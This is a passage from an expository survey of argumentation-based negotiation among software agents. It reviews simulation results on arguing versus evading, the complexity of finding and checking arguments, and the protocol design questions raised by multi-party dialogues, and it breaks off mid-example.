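In the three-agent society, suppose agent 0 needs capability Y from agent 1 for an action worth £900. It can offer at most £899, and agent 1 owes no penalty for refusing Y. But agent 0 also has a right to capability X from agent 1, with a penalty of £200, and it can't use X in the same slot. If the two agents move the £200 penalty from X to Y, the offer becomes worth £1,099 to agent 1, which is enough for it to provide Y.

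In this version of the strategy, the agent gave up only rights that were redundant in the current slot. In a second version, the agent gave up rights connected with future actions. It chose actions with high rewards, because it could afford to pay for help with those and didn't need the penalty.

| Strategy | Actions completed | Total messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why at the first rejection, no trading | 61.5% | 112,164 |
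| Also trade redundant rights in the current slot | 69.4% | 10.1% fewer |
| Also trade rights from future slots | 71.9% | 13.8% fewer |

The standard errors for the completion rates are between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Trading from future slots did better because an agent had more slots in which to look for a right it could give up. Each trade took extra messages, but successful trades saved the agent from approaching one seller after another.

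These gains depend partly on the rule that idle sellers want more than £1,000. An agent with nothing else to do would turn down £900 for an empty slot, and moving a penalty was a way around that refusal. If idle agents accepted lower offers, more actions would go ahead without the need to move a penalty, so there would be less to gain from trading rights or arguing about them.

### Argue, or ask somebody else?

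*Is it worth arguing*, an earlier simulation study by Karunatillake and Jennings, compared arguing after a refusal with two alternatives. An agent could *evade* the conflict by trying another partner, or *re-plan* by delaying the action.

This society had 75 agents, with 25 for each of three capabilities. Each agent had one task, worth £10,000 on average, with 50 actions in a fixed order. Delays cost money, and a £10,000 task lost £50 for each extra time slot. The number of possible partners an agent knew for each capability ranged from one to all 25. The researchers tested 14 levels in this range, with 50 runs for each.

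In this simulation, a seller that refused explained that it was busy or named the lowest price it would consider, and it could suggest other times. Arguing did not involve roles. An evading buyer made one offer, at the highest price it could afford, and moved on if the seller refused.

When agents knew only one partner for each capability, evading didn't help because they had nobody else to ask. Agents that evaded lost an average of £394,250 to delays across the society, while those that argued lost £213,487. This is a large difference, since the tasks were worth about £750,000 in total.

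As agents got to know more partners, the advantage disappeared. Always evading overtook always arguing when agents knew somewhere between four and six partners per capability. With all 25 partners available, the results were as follows:

| Strategy | Delay penalties | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Evade with one partner, then delay | £254,634 | 14,398 |
| Argue with one partner, then delay | £216,523 | 21,473 |
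| Evade with every partner | £21,689 | 33,837 |
| Evade with all but the last, then argue | £15,801 | 28,500 |
| Argue with the first, then evade | £14,874 | 38,608 |
| Argue with every partner | £24,919 | 51,425 |

Arguing did worst on both measures among the four strategies that agents applied to every partner. Agents that argued got lower prices, but sellers were then more likely to break the agreement for a better offer, which they could do in this simulation without paying compensation. Evading agents paid more from the start, and their agreements lasted longer.

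The two types of agent therefore differed both in whether they gave reasons and in how much they offered. An agent that offered its highest price and also asked for reasons might have done better than either type. The best strategies also differed little in cost. Arguing with only the last partner saved £5,888 compared with never arguing, which is less than 1% of the total value of the tasks.

Karunatillake and Jennings recommend arguing as a last resort, while the 2009 experiments favoured asking for reasons as early as possible. These findings are compatible because the first concerns which partner to argue with, and the second concerns when to ask for reasons during a conversation with one partner. A sensible agent might try several partners quickly and, if it has to persuade one of them, ask for its reasons immediately. Neither simulation tested that combination.

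### What the simulated agents got for free

In the 2009 experiments, agents judged premises with a true-or-false function that used none of their resources, and the judgments were easy. Karunatillake and colleagues created ignorance by deleting roles from the agents' knowledge, so an agent could be unaware of a role but never believed in one that did not exist. Agents also never lied, so one that accepted every role another agent told it about would never have made a mistake. The experiments are therefore a better test of sharing facts than of settling disputes.

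Some other ways to share facts take less computation. With 30 agents and three roles, a complete list of who acts which role has 90 entries. Publishing it at the start would have prevented every disagreement in the three-role experiments. A public list isn't always practical, because roles change and some agents would want to keep theirs private. But comparing arguing with a public list would be a harder test than comparing it with a society that leaves every mistake uncorrected.

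A chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) reports a simulation in which agents negotiated using threats and promises of reward. Agents that considered the credibility of the proponent, the agent making the threat or promise, did better than agents that judged an argument only by how important the threatened or promised goal was to the hearer. Each run had 1,000 encounters between two agents, and the researchers repeated each setting ten times. However, the agents that considered credibility entered a negotiation only if the proponent was credible, so part of their success may come from avoiding unpromising conversations. Both agents also had the same fixed reputation, 0.8. An agent that builds up a good reputation to exploit it later would be a harder test.

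Using money also simplified the agents' decisions. A buyer knew what each offer would cost, and a seller only had to check whether the price met its own minimum. The full framework also allows offers such as Ben's week of teaching. To choose among those, an agent has to estimate what it would give up by performing each action and guess what the action is worth to another agent.

The measure of efficiency leaves out even more. Karunatillake and colleagues used the number of messages to represent the amount of computation, reasoning that longer conversations usually require more work. This is reasonable if every message takes about the same effort, but raising an offer from £200 to £201 takes almost none, while finding a good argument and checking the reply may take a lot. A society that replaces many offers with a few arguments could therefore send fewer messages and still do more computation.

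In recent work with language models, the two measures moved in opposite directions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 720 simulated supply-chain negotiations in which GPT-5.2 used low, medium or high reasoning effort. Higher effort means more computation before each message, and it reduced the average number of rounds from 2.95 at low effort to 2.53 at high effort. The faster deals were worth more once the cost of delay was included, but without that cost, efficiency did not differ significantly. These agents bargained without an argumentation protocol, so the study is evidence about the two measures and not about arguing.

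### Tests by other researchers

Such experiments were rare at the time. Pasquier and colleagues cite a review of 74 articles on automated negotiation, only seven of which used argumentation. Several later studies examined deliberation instead of negotiation.

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) gave two agents a shared goal and a set of possible actions. Each agent had half of the available arguments about which values, such as safety or efficiency, an action would promote or damage. The agents ranked these values differently. They took turns presenting arguments until they agreed on an action or ran out of things to say. For comparison, the researchers checked whether any action was acceptable to both agents before they exchanged arguments.

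They scored each result by whether the agents would accept it if they knew all the arguments. An agreed action scored 3 if both agents would accept it, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would. No agreement scored 0. Across about 1.8 million runs, with up to 200 arguments, the dialogue did better for every combination of settings. The whole experiment took less than an hour on an ordinary workstation, so these particular dialogues needed little computation as well as being short.

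The scoring was somewhat hard on the agents that didn't argue. If several actions were acceptable to both agents from the start, the researchers used the score of the worst one, reasoning that the method could guarantee no more. Agents choosing at random among those actions would do better on average. Still, the agents that argued did clearly better in every setting, which is good evidence that pooling arguments helps when each agent knows only half of them.

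Toniolo, Norman and Sycara used a more realistic example in *An Empirical Study of Argumentation Schemes for Deliberative Dialogue*, in which a local authority and a humanitarian organisation had to coordinate an evacuation after a disaster. Each agent had its own plan, with about five objectives and 50 actions. Both plans made sense separately, but they conflicted. For instance, the authority might have to shut off a contaminated water supply that the organisation needed for a field hospital. If the authority explains this, the organisation can move the hospital or open it at another time.

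Toniolo and colleagues compared three protocols. Under the simplest, an agent could only accept or reject a proposed action. Under another, one agent could object and the other could defend its proposal. The most flexible protocol let both agents support and attack arguments throughout the dialogue. The agents that shared reasons ended up with fewer conflicts between their plans, and the benefit was greatest in the hardest problems. Part of the difference probably arose because, after the dialogue, agents that received no reasons chose new times for their actions at random. A good planner could at least have learned from which proposals the other agent rejected.

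How much arguing appears to help depends a lot on the alternative. *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues* (Kok, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) compared strategies in 1,000 generated scenarios. The agents shared a goal but also had goals of their own, and they could attack an argument's premises, its conclusion or the step between them. Agents that argued made about 26 moves per dialogue, compared with 14 for agents that only proposed and rejected options. Arguing also raised the total value of the outcome to the agents from about 5 to about 10.

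Arguing improved the outcome in this study but made the dialogues longer, whereas in the 2009 market it reduced the number of messages. The market agents met repeatedly and could reuse what they learned, but each dialogue in this study was a separate problem.

Kok and colleagues then tried agents that proposed every option they knew and never rejected any. These agents did about as well as the ones that argued. Agents that could reject but not argue had often rejected every proposal, which left them with nothing. Much of the benefit of arguing therefore came from avoiding deadlock, which a rule against rejecting proposals also does. Kok and colleagues point out that arguing still lets self-interested agents defend their preferences and leaves a record of which options were clearly bad. They had not yet found a way to use that record to improve decisions.

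In *Case-Based strategies for argumentation dialogues in agent societies*, Heras Barberá, Jordan Prunera and colleagues (2013) built agents that choose their arguments based on what happened in earlier disputes. They evaluated the system in a real customer-support application rather than an invented scenario. Learning from past cases could help with a limitation of the 2009 framework, whose agents use the same standard arguments on everyone.

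A more recent system, *ArgRE* (2026), uses formal argumentation when agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. It works out which proposed requirements survive the attacks on them. In five case studies, an automatic text-similarity score measured how closely the final requirements matched the meaning of the original ones. ArgRE averaged 94.9%, while two other systems averaged 89.0% and 92.6%. But a version of ArgRE without the argumentation step also averaged 94.9%. Formal argumentation made no difference to the average on this measure, so it can't explain why ArgRE scored higher than the other systems.

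## What does a dialogue between two agents cost to compute?

The resources a dialogue needs depend on how many messages the agents exchange and how much they compute before sending each one. The market simulations mainly measured the messages, and counted no computation for judging premises. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, analysed both for agents that reason in propositional logic. They proved that three simple kinds of dialogue always end after a modest number of messages, but that an agent may have to solve an intractable problem before sending even one.

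### What an agent checks before it speaks

In their model, each agent has a private knowledge base of formulas and can also use the contents of the two commitment stores. The formulas are ranked by how strongly the agents believe them, and an argument is as strong as its weakest premise. An argument survives an undercut if it is stronger than the undercutting argument, or if other acceptable arguments defend it.

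An agent's *attitude* determines how much it checks. Three attitudes govern what it may assert, and three matching ones govern what it may accept from the other agent.

| When asserting *p* | When accepting *p* | What the agent has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Credulous | It can build an argument for *p* |
| Careful | Cautious | It can build an argument for *p*, and no stronger argument for not-*p* |
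| Thoughtful | Skeptical | It can build an acceptable argument for *p* |

A thoughtful agent is stricter than a careful one in some cases and more permissive in others. Suppose the carrier's agent can argue that a van can call because van 7 is available, but has a stronger argument that van 7 is not available because it is in the garage. A careful agent may still assert that a van can call, because it has no argument that no van can, but a thoughtful agent is not allowed to, because it also considers attacks on the premises. A thoughtful agent can, however, disregard a strong argument against its claim if an even stronger argument undercuts the opposing one. A careful agent can't do this because it never checks whether the opposing argument is itself defeated.

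An agent's attitudes to assertion and acceptance can differ. A confident but skeptical agent asserts anything it can argue for, including things it would refuse to accept from another agent. Parsons and colleagues see some sense in this for an agent with limited resources, which can assert what seems reasonable and look for better support only if the other agent objects. But such an agent can mislead a credulous or cautious partner without deliberately lying.

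The guarantees are better when both agents have the same attitudes. If both are careful and cautious, an agent can convince the other of *p* only if it believes *p* more strongly than either agent believes the opposite. If both are thoughtful and skeptical, *p* must be acceptable to both by the end of the dialogue. In either case *p* may still be false, because both agents may lack the relevant information.

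### Why the dialogues are short

Suppose the shop's agent asks whether a van can come on Thursday. The carrier's agent answers yes or no, or says that it can't tell. The shop's agent then accepts or challenges the answer and its premises, much as in the strict persuasion protocol described earlier. The dialogue ends when a message is repeated.

This is the information-seeking protocol. The inquiry protocol links several such exchanges, and the agents take turns supplying steps of a proof. The persuasion protocol also lets an agent answer a claim with its opposite.

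| Dialogue | The maximum number of messages grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Information-seeking | The number of formulas in the answering agent's knowledge base |
| Inquiry | The number of formulas in the two knowledge bases together |
| Persuasion | The number of formulas in the larger knowledge base |

In the worst case, the answering agent's argument uses every formula it knows. If it knows 20 formulas, an information-seeking dialogue takes about 25 messages. A few of these ask the question and obtain the premises, and each premise then takes one message or slightly more.

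The ban on repetition guarantees that a dialogue ends, because the agents have finitely many formulas and can build only finitely many messages from them. But the dialogue could still be very long, since an agent can assert any set of its formulas, and 20 formulas have more than a million subsets. The much lower limits in the table come from the rigid protocols, which restrict the agents to the premises of the argument under discussion.

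### What the short dialogues miss

That rigidity can prevent two agents from reaching a conclusion that follows from their combined knowledge. Parsons and colleagues give an example in which one agent knows that *q* implies *p* and that *r* implies *p*, and the other knows *r*, so together they can prove *p*.

For instance, the carrier's agent might know that a van can call if van 7 is repaired, and also if van 4 is free. The garage's agent knows that van 4 is free. If the carrier's agent opens with the rule about van 4, the garage's agent supplies the missing fact and the two can prove that a van can call. If it opens with the rule about van 7, the garage's agent has nothing to add, and the inquiry ends without either agent mentioning van 4.

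Strict turn-taking causes a similar problem. Suppose one agent knows that *q* implies *p*, while the other knows *r* and that *r* implies *q*. If the second agent contributes its rule, it is then the first agent's turn to supply *r*, which it doesn't know.

A revised protocol fixes the problems in both examples. An agent states every relevant rule at once, and it can pass if it has nothing to add. The maximum length of a dialogue still grows only in proportion to the combined size of the knowledge bases. But the agents can still miss a proof, because an agent may add only to what the other has just said. An agent that knows a crucial step in a different branch of the proof may never get the chance to contribute it.

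Information-seeking can also fail when one agent has a hidden reason for doubt. Suppose the carrier's agent says a van can come because the bridge is open. The shop's agent has a stronger argument that the bridge is closed, based on last week's notice, but the carrier's agent knows that the council has withdrawn the notice. The shop's agent challenges the premise, the carrier's agent restates it, and the shop's agent challenges it again, which ends the dialogue. The protocol never required the shop's agent to mention the notice, so the carrier's agent had no reason to say the council had withdrawn it.

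The persuasion protocol has a similar limitation, and Parsons and colleagues suggest letting agents argue about each other's counter-arguments and return to earlier points. That would make the dialogues more useful but longer.

### Why it is hard to find an argument

Before a confident agent asserts a claim, it has to find an argument for it, which requires a consistent set of premises that entails the claim. Consistency matters because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. An agent that has stored both "van 7 is available" and "van 7 is not available" could otherwise use the pair to prove any claim. Deciding whether a knowledge base entails a claim is already co-NP-complete. (A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is hard for it.) Deciding whether the knowledge base contains a consistent set of premises that entails the claim is sigma-2-complete.

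To prove this, Parsons and colleagues start from the standard sigma-2 problem, which has the same form as the earlier contract example, where the shop has to make the formula true whatever the carrier does. They turn this into a problem about arguments in two steps:

1. For each of the shop's terms, they put two statements in an agent's knowledge base, one saying that the term is true and the other that it is false.
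2. They make the contract formula the claim for which the agent needs an argument.

A consistent set of premises can include at most one statement from each pair, so it represents the shop's choice of terms. The set entails the claim exactly when, under those terms, the formula is true whatever the carrier chooses. The agent therefore has an argument exactly when the shop has a winning choice.

In their small example, the formula is "(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*)", where the shop sets *x* and the carrier sets *y*. The statement that *x* is true entails the whole formula, so it is a complete argument. With many terms, finding the right set of statements can be much harder.

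The obvious method is to try every subset of the knowledge base. The times below assume a computer that tests a million subsets per second, which is optimistic because each test includes solving a co-NP-complete problem.

| Formulas | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | About 18 minutes |
| 50 | About 10^15 | About 36 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more formulas in the same time. Better search methods skip most subsets in many practical cases, but the hardness result makes it unlikely that any method avoids exponential growth in every case.

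Deciding whether an argument has an undercutter is also sigma-2-complete, because the agent has to find another argument, against one of the premises. The amount of computation therefore depends on the agent's attitude. A confident agent needs to find one argument. A careful agent also has to rule out a stronger argument for the opposite claim, which it can do by searching only the formulas it believes more strongly. A thoughtful agent has to consider undercutters, the arguments that undercut those, and so on.

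A challenge can reduce this work for the agent that sends it. A credulous agent would otherwise have to search for its own argument for *p*, but once it has the other agent's premises, it only needs to check them. A longer dialogue may therefore need less computation than a shorter one.

### Checking an argument is easier than finding one

Creignou, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Sets of Boolean Connectives that make Argumentation Easier*, break the check into three parts:

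- The premises are consistent.
- Together they entail the claim.
- If any one premise is removed, the rest no longer entail the claim.

Consistency is an NP problem and entailment a co-NP problem. The third part is also an NP problem, because for each premise, an assignment that makes the others true and the claim false shows that the agent needs that premise. A problem belongs to the class **DP** if it combines an NP question and a co-NP question and requires "yes" to both. Checking an argument is DP-complete, which puts it below sigma-2 on the usual assumption that the classes differ.

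The check remains hard even for a very short claim. *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (Creignou, Egly and Schmidt, 2013) shows this by taking a list of clauses, such as "*a* or not *b*", adding "or *u*" to each, and making *u* the claim. The new clauses entail *u* exactly when the original ones contradict each other, and they form a minimal support exactly when removing any one of the original clauses would remove that contradiction. Recognising a list of contradictory clauses with this property is a known DP-complete problem.

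Parsons and colleagues proved that it is pi-2-complete to decide whether a set of premises that entails a claim is minimal. This seems to conflict with the DP result, because checking minimality is only one part of the full check and shouldn't be harder than the whole.

This is because their problem allows inconsistent premises. The proof reuses all the pairs of statements from the contract example together as the support. Each pair is a contradiction, so the set trivially entails the contract formula. The set counts as minimal if no consistent subset entails the formula. Deciding whether the set is minimal therefore means solving the contract problem again, with "yes" and "no" swapped.

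The proof is correct for the problem as stated, but an agent that checks a real argument has an easier task. An argument's premises are consistent by definition, so every subset of them is consistent too. Adding premises never destroys an entailment, so if some smaller set of the premises entails the claim, the full set with one unnecessary premise removed also entails it. The agent can therefore check 20 premises by deleting each one in turn, which takes 20 tests instead of a million. Each test can still be hard, but together they form an NP problem. The pi-2 result is therefore a poor estimate of how hard it is to check minimality in a dialogue.

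Requiring minimality also doesn't make it harder to decide whether an argument exists, because an agent that finds any consistent set of premises supporting the conclusion can then remove the unnecessary ones. Wooldridge, Dunne and Parsons leave minimality out of their definition in *On the Complexity of Linking Deductive and Abstract Argument Systems* and describe it as generally "an aesthetic criterion". It is still useful in a dialogue, because every unnecessary premise gives the other agent something irrelevant to challenge.

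Minimality matters more when an agent wants to use a particular premise. For example, the shop's agent might want to build an argument on something the carrier's agent has just conceded. Without the minimality condition, it could add the concession to any argument, as long as the result was consistent. The condition requires that the conclusion not follow from the other premises alone. Deciding whether such an argument exists is sigma-2-complete.

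### The cost of settling the whole dispute

After an agent finds an argument, counter-arguments may still defeat it. An argument is *warranted* if every counter-argument to it is defeated by a warranted counter-argument. In *The complexity of the warranted formula problem in propositional argumentation*, Gorogiannis and Hirsch (2010) proved that deciding whether a claim is warranted is PSPACE-complete under two natural versions of this definition. The contract game in which the shop and the carrier take turns fixing terms is also in PSPACE. The two problems have a similar structure, because a warranted argument needs an answer to every objection, and those answers must survive further objections.

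The work is often easier if all the arguments and attacks are already listed, as in Dung's frameworks. *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, by Dvořák and Dunne, collects the results for the main standards of acceptance. In the table, an extension is a set of arguments that meets the standard in the first column.

| Standard | Is the argument in some extension? | Is it in every extension? | Is this set an extension? |
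|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | In P | In P | In P |
| Admissible | NP-complete | Always no | In P |
| Complete | NP-complete | In P | In P |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Pi-2-complete | Co-NP-complete |

The grounded extension is the only standard here for which every decision problem is in P. Under the admissible standard, no argument is in every extension, because the empty set is always admissible. Under the complete standard, an argument is in every extension exactly when it is in the grounded extension.

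A short construction shows why it is hard to decide whether an argument belongs to some admissible set. It turns a formula made of clauses into a dispute:

- The main argument is that the formula can be true.
- Each clause gives an argument that attacks the main one, on the grounds that the clause is false.
- For each basic proposition, such as *x*, there is an argument for *x* and an argument for not-*x*. These attack each other, and each attacks the arguments about clauses that it would make true.

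To defend the main argument, an agent must answer the attack from every clause without using both *x* and not-*x*. This is the same as finding an assignment that makes the formula true.

Showing that an argument belongs to every preferred extension is harder. A single preferred extension that omits the argument would disprove the claim, but even checking such a counterexample is difficult. An agent has to confirm that the set is admissible, which is easy, and that no larger admissible set contains it, which is a co-NP problem.

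These results measure the size of a dispute by its number of arguments, and a small knowledge base can produce a very large number of them. Suppose a carrier has 20 vans, and its agent's knowledge base contains one formula per van, stating that the van is available. Any ten of those formulas form a minimal argument for the claim that at least ten vans are available, so the agent has 184,756 arguments for that one claim. With 30 vans and a claim about 15, it has about 155 million. A method that is fast relative to the number of arguments may still be far too slow if the agent must first build them all.

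### Some disputes cannot be short

If the agents do all this reasoning by exchanging arguments, some disputes have to be very long. An agent can easily show that an argument belongs to an admissible set by presenting the set, but showing that it belongs to none is co-NP-complete. If agents could always do so in a polynomial number of easily checked messages, the transcript would be a short proof and NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers expect is false.

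In 2003, Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved a stronger result about one game, in which each party has to answer the other's latest argument if it can. For some disputes in this game, the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of arguments, whether or not NP equals co-NP.

The short dialogues in Parsons and colleagues' model are consistent with this, because the agents decide privately which arguments are acceptable and exchange only the premises. The protocol keeps the conversation short, but the agents may do exponential work between messages, and they may also stop without finding an answer. Changing the protocol can shift work between the computation and the conversation, but it can't eliminate all of it.

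### Simpler languages

Parsons and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the time proofs take in propositional logic, and suggest using a language in which proof is faster, such as *Horn clauses*. These can express facts ("van 4 is free"), rules ("if van 4 is free and the bridge is open, a van can call") and prohibitions ("vans 4 and 7 are not both free"), but not "van 4 or van 7 is free", which leaves two possibilities open.

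Creignou and colleagues' two studies show how much different restrictions help.

| Language | Does an argument exist? | Is this an argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Full propositional logic | Sigma-2-complete | DP-complete |
| "And" and "or", without negation | Co-NP-complete | DP-complete |
| Horn clauses | NP-complete | In P |
| Horn clauses without prohibitions or negative facts | In P | In P |

With Horn clauses, an agent can quickly check an argument it is given, but finding its own can still be hard. Suppose there are three arrangements for each of 20 deliveries, and each arrangement says that certain vans are in use and others are not. To argue that all the deliveries are covered, the agent has to choose one arrangement for each delivery without saying that the same van is both in use and not in use. There are about 3.5 billion combinations. Creignou and colleagues use a puzzle with this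 structure in one of their proofs.

The restriction in the last row of the table makes arguments easier to find, but it also removes the reason for arguing. If an agent can state only facts and rules with positive conclusions, its whole knowledge base is consistent, because all the statements hold when every basic proposition is true. The agent therefore has an argument for any claim its knowledge base entails and need not search for a consistent subset. But it cannot prove that another agent's premise is false, so undercuts are impossible and two such agents have no way to express a disagreement.

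The language without negation has a similar limitation, and checking an argument in it is harder than deciding whether one exists, which reverses the usual relationship. The knowledge base is always consistent, so deciding whether an argument exists takes only one entailment test. To check a particular argument, the agent must also confirm that every premise is necessary. Deciding whether some argument uses a particular premise is harder still, and remains sigma-2-complete.

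Another option is *defeasible logic*, which uses rules that normally hold but have exceptions. For example, a van normally takes 20 minutes to reach the shop, but takes longer if the bridge is closed. A designer can rank the rules so that the exception overrides the general rule. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can draw all the conclusions of a basic propositional version in time proportional to the size of the rule set. Rules can have negative conclusions, so agents can disagree in this language, which makes it a better choice for many protocols than Horn clauses without prohibitions.

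The speed comes partly from leaving out reasoning by cases. An agent that knows only that one of two vans is free can't conclude that a van can come, even if either van would do. Choosing which rules to reveal in a dispute is a separate problem that fast inference doesn't solve.

### Keeping part of the problem small

A problem may be manageable even when the input is large, if one part of it stays small. Computer scientists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* if the rapid growth in running time depends only on that part, called the parameter. For example, a method might take 2^*k* × *n* steps, where *n* is the size of the input and *k* is the parameter. If *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, the method takes about a million steps.

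*Parameterized Complexity of Logic-Based Argumentation in Schaefer's Framework* (2021) shows that taking the length of the claim as a parameter doesn't help much with checking arguments, even though agents often argue about short claims such as "a van can call". Checking is fixed-parameter tractable for Horn clauses and a few similar languages, but it was already in P for those. For the other languages in the study, it remains hard even when the claim is short. The proof with "or *u*" helps explain why, since its claim is a single letter and all the difficulty is in the premises.

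Limiting the number of formulas works better when combined with a simple language. An agent with ten Horn formulas has only 1,024 subsets to try, and it can test each one quickly. In full propositional logic, ten formulas can be long and complicated enough to make even one test hard.

For Dung's frameworks, a designer can also check whether the attacks form a loop. Dvořák and Dunne explain that if they never do, every argument is either in the grounded extension or attacked by it. The grounded extension is then also the only preferred extension, and an agent can compute it in polynomial time. But two arguments that attack each other form a loop. This happens whenever two agents contradict each other and neither has the stronger argument, as when the carrier's and the garage's records disagreed about van 7.

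### What solvers can do

Many NP-complete problems are manageable in practice because programmers have spent decades improving *SAT solvers*, programs that look for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. To check whether an argument belongs to an admissible set, an argumentation program can translate the dispute into a formula and pass it to a solver. Any solution gives an admissible set that contains the argument.

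This approach suits the NP-complete entries in the table of Dung's standards. Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, such as deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension, generally have no compact translation into a single formula. A program can call the SAT solver repeatedly, ruling out one candidate at a time, but it may need very many calls. Dvořák and Dunne note that methods that work reasonably well on NP and co-NP problems may do worse at the second level, and that the difference showed in the first International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) in 2015.

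The way a program uses the solver also matters. *SAT based Algorithms for Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments* compares four methods for finding all the acceptable arguments in a dispute. The simplest queries the solver about each argument separately. Another looks for a solution that includes as many newly acceptable arguments as possible, so that one call can settle many. On the benchmarks from all the ICCMA competitions up to that point, the two optimised methods consistently did much better than the simpler ones.

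These tests are encouraging for an agent that already has a complete list of arguments and attacks. An agent in a dialogue usually starts with a knowledge base and has to build the arguments first. It may also have to update the list whenever the other agent makes a new assertion. A benchmark that starts from a finished list doesn't measure the computation needed for either step.

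## How does the cost grow with more agents, roles and obligations?

Parsons and colleagues proved their results for two agents, but the simulated market had 30. The rough counts that follow don't come from either study. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, and 60 form 1,770. Three roles allow 3 relationships between different roles, and 20 roles allow 190. If each relationship can carry a commitment in either direction for each of three capabilities, three roles need up to 18 penalty values, and 20 roles need up to 1,140.

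A computer can easily store all of these, but combinations grow much faster than pairs. Thirty agents can form about a billion different groups, and there are about 590 trillion ways to distribute ten items among them. Many of the hard problems in a large society involve choosing among combinations like these.

### Choosing which obligations to honour

Andy could choose between two tasks by comparing two penalties. The choice is harder when an agent has many obligations and only some of them conflict. Suppose a carrier has two vans and two drivers, Ann and Bob, and has promised five customers help on Thursday morning:

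| Obligation | What it needs | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Move furniture for the shop | Van 7 and Ann | £100 |
| Lend a van to the hotel | Van 7 | £70 |
| Take medicines to the clinic | Van 4 and Ann | £80 |
| Take paper to the school | Van 4 and Bob | £40 |
| Help at the depot | Bob | £30 |

Each van and each driver can do only one job. If the carrier's agent starts with the job that has the largest penalty and keeps adding whatever still fits, it will help the shop and the school and pay £180 for refusing the other three. Refusing the shop and the school instead would cost £140.

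With five obligations, the agent can check all 32 combinations, but each extra obligation doubles the number. Mathematicians call the general problem *maximum-weight independent set*. Each obligation is a dot weighted by its penalty, and a line joins two dots if their obligations conflict. The agent needs the set of dots with the greatest total weight and no lines between them. This is NP-hard when the lines can join any pairs, and obligations can produce any pattern of lines, because each line could represent a van or driver that two jobs both need. The difficulty comes from conflicts more tangled than the carrier's, whose five jobs form a simple chain that a program could solve quickly even if it were much longer.

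Auctioneers face a similar problem when bidders want bundles of items, since two bids conflict if they include the same item. Dunne and Chevaleyre note in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning* that choosing the best set of bids is NP-hard in general, but that powerful heuristics exist. Similar heuristics may let an agent with a few dozen obligations manage well in practice.

The agent also needs to know the correct penalties. In an example from Karunatillake and colleagues, Andy works on his thesis instead of Cindy's software because he doesn't know that the university will pay a large penalty if the software is late. Correcting one penalty can affect many other agents. If the shop convinces the carrier that its penalty is really £150, all five of the carrier's decisions reverse, and the hotel, the clinic and the depot lose their bookings even though they weren't part of the conversation.

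In the 2009 simulations, each agent could take only one action per time slot, which avoided the hard version of this problem. Two obligations conflicted only if they fell in the same slot, so an agent could choose the best option for each slot separately. Jobs that last several slots are also manageable if their times are fixed and the agent does one job at a time. The problem becomes hard again when jobs share several vans and drivers.

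### Conversations with three or more speakers

If all five customers could talk to the carrier together, they might find a better arrangement, such as the hotel waiting until noon. But a protocol for such a conversation needs rules that a two-party protocol doesn't. Dignum and Vreeswijk, in *Towards a Test Bed for Multi-Party Dialogues*, observe that most protocols for several agents are sets of two-party conversations, in which one agent sends a message to everyone and each recipient replies only to that agent.

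One example is a traveller's agent booking a holiday. The flight and hotel agents could negotiate dates with each other while the traveller's agent listened and objected if the price rose too far. This could save the traveller's agent from choosing a flight, finding the hotel full, and starting again.

The designer has to settle several questions:

- Who may speak next? Two agents can simply alternate. A larger group might use a fixed order, a chairperson, or a forum where anyone can post at any time.
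- Who is the message for, and who else hears it? A request may lead the agent it addresses to plan a job, while an agent that overhears it drops its own plan to do the same job. A speaker may also want a third party to hear, as when an employee copies in a manager to prove that they made an enquiry.
- Who is taking part? If agents can join and leave, "everyone agrees" has no clear meaning until the rules define who counts.
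- When does the dialogue end? Persuasion might succeed when all the agents are convinced, when most are, or when certain chosen agents are. A chairperson or a majority might have the power to close the discussion.

The ban on repetition also needs reconsidering, because a third agent that repeats an argument may be showing wider support for it.

Dignum and Vreeswijk built a simple forum in which three agents each had seven turns. In their sample dialogue, Arie asks how to repair a flat tyre. Bill suggests buying a new one, and Claude suggests finding and sealing the leak. Arie can't get to the hardware shop, but he finds and repairs the leak after Claude explains that a punctured tyre will produce bubbles in a bucket of water. Both suggestions stay on the forum, so the inquiry can continue if one fails, whereas it ended when the carrier's agent mentioned van 7 instead of van 4. But these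 agents were honest and cooperative, and because the number of turns was fixed, they didn't have to decide when to stop.

### A public debate

*On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion* (Bonzon and Maudet, 2011) describes agents that debate on a public board whether to accept one argument, called the *issue*. The agents all know the same arguments but may disagree about which ones attack which. Supporters and opponents take turns, and a central authority picks one move from the side whose turn it is. Each move asserts or denies an attack and must change whether the issue is accepted, much as in Prakken's relevance rule. An attack counts if more agents have asserted it than denied it.

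The debate always ends, because no agent may repeat a move. With 30 agents and ten arguments, it can take at most 3,000 moves, since each agent can comment once on each of the 100 possible attacks. Checking whether a move is relevant also takes polynomial time, because the protocol uses the grounded extension. So neither the number of moves nor the work of enforcing the rules is a serious obstacle.

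The outcome is less reliable. Bonzon and Maudet compare it with a merged view, which contains every attack that most of the agents believe in. One of their examples has the same structure as the following dispute about whether a van should come at six:

- Agent 1 is against six o'clock because the night shift will be using the loading bay. It thinks that the night shift could unload the van.
- Agent 2 is in favour. It thinks that the van would fit in the bay and that the night shift could unload it.
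- Agent 3 is against because nobody will be free to unload. It thinks that the night shift will be too busy.

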